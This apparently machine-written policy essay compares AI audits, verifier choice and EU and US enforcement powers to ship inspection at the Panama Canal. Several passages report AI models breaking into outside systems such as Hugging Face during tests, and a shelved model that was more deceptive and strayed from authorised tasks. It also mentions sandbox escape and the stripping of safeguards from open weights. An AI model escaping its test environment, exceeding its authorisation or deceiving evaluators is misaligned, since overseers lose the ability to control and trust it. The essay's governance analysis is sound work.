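California is setting up oversight of AI verifiers and auditors but doesn't require companies to use them, much as a port might license pilots without requiring ships to take one. Would-be verifiers must obtain the state's designation by 2028, and a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Verification is also voluntary in Connecticut, but a certificate can help a company defend itself in a civil case. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to undergo an audit.

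An audit at fixed intervals is more like a periodic survey of a ship than a lock, because a developer can release a new model between audits. At METR's doubling time of about 110 days, the length of software task that models can complete would grow this much between checks:

- one year: 2^(365 ÷ 110), or about 10 times
- six months: 2^(182 ÷ 110), or about 3 times

The interval in the federal bill is therefore better than the one in Illinois, but neither would catch a dangerous model on the day of its release. The law would have to require a check at each release to do that.

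### Whether developers should choose their verifier

The best case for giving developers a choice is that nobody yet knows how to do this work well. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that governments authorise several private bodies to oversee developers, and let those bodies compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers that opted in and met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball doubts that a single central regulator could adapt quickly enough to keep up with the technology.

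That argument is serious, because a government that wrote one official test in 2025 would probably be using a bad test now, whereas competing verifiers could each try something different. A developer can also have good reasons to prefer one verifier, such as better security for the developer's secrets or more experience with its kind of model.

But the verifiers would also compete to please the companies they check. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under the current American proposals, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors trusted the agencies' ratings until the housing market fell, but banks paid for those ratings and could go to another agency if the first didn't give their securities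 the top rating.

Even honest verifiers make mistakes, which a developer can exploit if it can choose its verifier. Suppose each of five verifiers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A developer that tries them all has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). A public register of every attempt would expose the repeated attempts, but the developer could still pick the verifier it expected to be most lenient.

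Shipowners also choose and pay their verifiers, classification societies such as Lloyd's Register, which issue many of their load line certificates. The system mostly works, but the tanker Erika had a valid certificate from its society when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, and French courts later found the society partly to blame for the oil spill. Port inspectors and the canal's lock staff, whom the owner doesn't choose, provide a second check. Shipping is therefore a precedent for developer-chosen verifiers only if someone the developer doesn't choose also checks.

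The Institute for Law & AI would rather make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money. This gives the insurer a much better incentive to assess the danger accurately than a fee would. However, an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so it loses no more from a disaster ten times that size than from one that just reaches the limit. Insurers also set prices largely from past claims, and they have few AI catastrophes to go by.

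A pool that assigns the verifiers could keep much of what Ball wants. Several bodies could still develop rival methods and compete for work, but they would have to impress the pool's administrator rather than the developer. The administrator could give more work to verifiers whose findings held up in repeat tests. The administrator might become slow or political, but that seems a smaller danger than letting developers choose their own verifiers.

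### Who has to prove what

Even when a verifier is excellent, someone still has to use its finding to decide whether the system stops. The result often depends on what happens while that person is still unsure, and at a lock, the ship waits during that time.

The European Union has the broadest powers over general-purpose models. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for them, through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to use the following steps:

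1. It requests documents and information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the Commission wants and the deadline.
2. It evaluates the model. A passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, allows independent experts to do this on the AI Office's behalf.
3. It requests measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model.

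The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Oddly, the article sets no such test for the harsher step of withdrawing a model, which, like the other measures, need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also talk to the developer first and make binding any safety commitments the developer offers. The rules call these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

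These powers let the Commission refuse a model, but it normally uses them after the model has gone on sale. The model stays available while officials gather evidence, so the developer benefits from any doubt.

The first test of these powers shows how long that can take. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems during tests the same summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information by mid-October.

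On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, at least five months after OpenAI's disclosure. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines could reach 3% of annual sales, but the Commission would have to show that the companies broke the Act, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing.

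Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that would require much more proof. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues give the scale of harm as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control.

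One good reason to involve a court is that a government that could switch off a model at will might do so to punish a company it disliked, even though millions of people may depend on the model. A judge can demand evidence and hear the company's side.

The word "imminent" is a problem because a capability test can show that a model is able to help someone build a weapon, but not that anyone is about to try. Under an equivalent rule at the Panama Canal, officials would have to persuade a judge that a particular ship was about to hit a particular rock. The canal authority avoids this by setting a limit in advance, with a margin, so nobody at the lock has to predict an accident. A court could play a similar role for AI if it only had to decide whether a model exceeded a limit, and if the model stayed off the market until the court ruled.

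In September, OpenAI applied a much lower standard of proof to itself when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Nobody had to establish that the model would cause a catastrophe. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

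| Case | Who decides | What someone must show | While the matter is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at Panama | The canal | The draft exceeds the limit | The ship waits |
| Model on sale in the EU | The European Commission | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | The model normally stays on sale |
| Model under Anthropic's draft bill | A court | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The government can't block it |
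| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model fell short of the company's standards | OpenAI held it back |

The OpenAI case most resembles the canal in its standard of proof. The company gave up a planned product launch over a failed test, which deserves credit and suggests that a low standard of proof is workable. The biggest difference is in who decided, because the same managers could have released the model and no outsider was in a position to stop them.

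A permit can require the operator to prove that its system is fit for use, while a regulator decides whether it has done so. California did this when it barred Waymo from freeways until the company could prove that its cars were fit for them. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models need no such permit to start selling.

### Hosted, downloadable and internal models

How effective a power of refusal is depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users reach it over the internet. Every request passes through those computers, so the developer can cut off one customer or withdraw the whole model within minutes, and a regulator can order it to do so.

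The developer controls the gate on its own system, as if a shipping line ran the lock its ships pass through. When the developer rents its computers, the cloud company that owns them could provide a second gate. But some of the largest cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers they host, so a regulator shouldn't assume they would be eager to use it.

For openly released weights, the only dependable check is one made before publication. The Commission could order a developer to take down its download page, but that wouldn't delete copies on other people's computers. Ball acknowledges that people with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards using very little compute, and that its developer usually can't monitor how they use it. That is why Moonshot tried to cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights.

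Ball nevertheless judged in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the added risk, but warned that this could change. The benefits are substantial, since outside researchers can study an open model and small companies can run it cheaply. But an open model is hard to recall, so a regulator who wants to limit its capabilities has to do so before release. After that, the only remaining checks are at the services the model tries to use, such as a bank that can decline a payment.

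Few governments seem ready for either job. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, assessed 24 countries' preparations up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for tasks such as controlling what deployed systems may do or governing open-source AI. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed some preparations, but secret arrangements would be of little use to developers trying to comply.

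A model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory may never face a public check. The European Commission says the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to developers that place them on the EU market. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a model can cause trouble elsewhere while its developer is still testing it, whereas a ship still under construction can't run aground in another port. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that those incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Some lawyers dispute this, and if they are right, the Act leaves a large gap in the oversight of models used internally.

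Ball would close this gap by regulating the company rather than each model, so that oversight covered everything the company builds, including what it never sells. Embedded evaluators could also help, since they are among the few outsiders who can see an internal model at work, but they are currently there because the developer agreed to have them.

An action limit is probably the quickest remedy. According to Constantin, the AI Office asks developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models can't break out of. An inspector who reached an outside address from a test computer could order the developer to stop the tests until it closed the opening, without having to prove that anyone was in danger. A failed connection would be weaker evidence, because a model good at hacking might find a way out that the inspector didn't.
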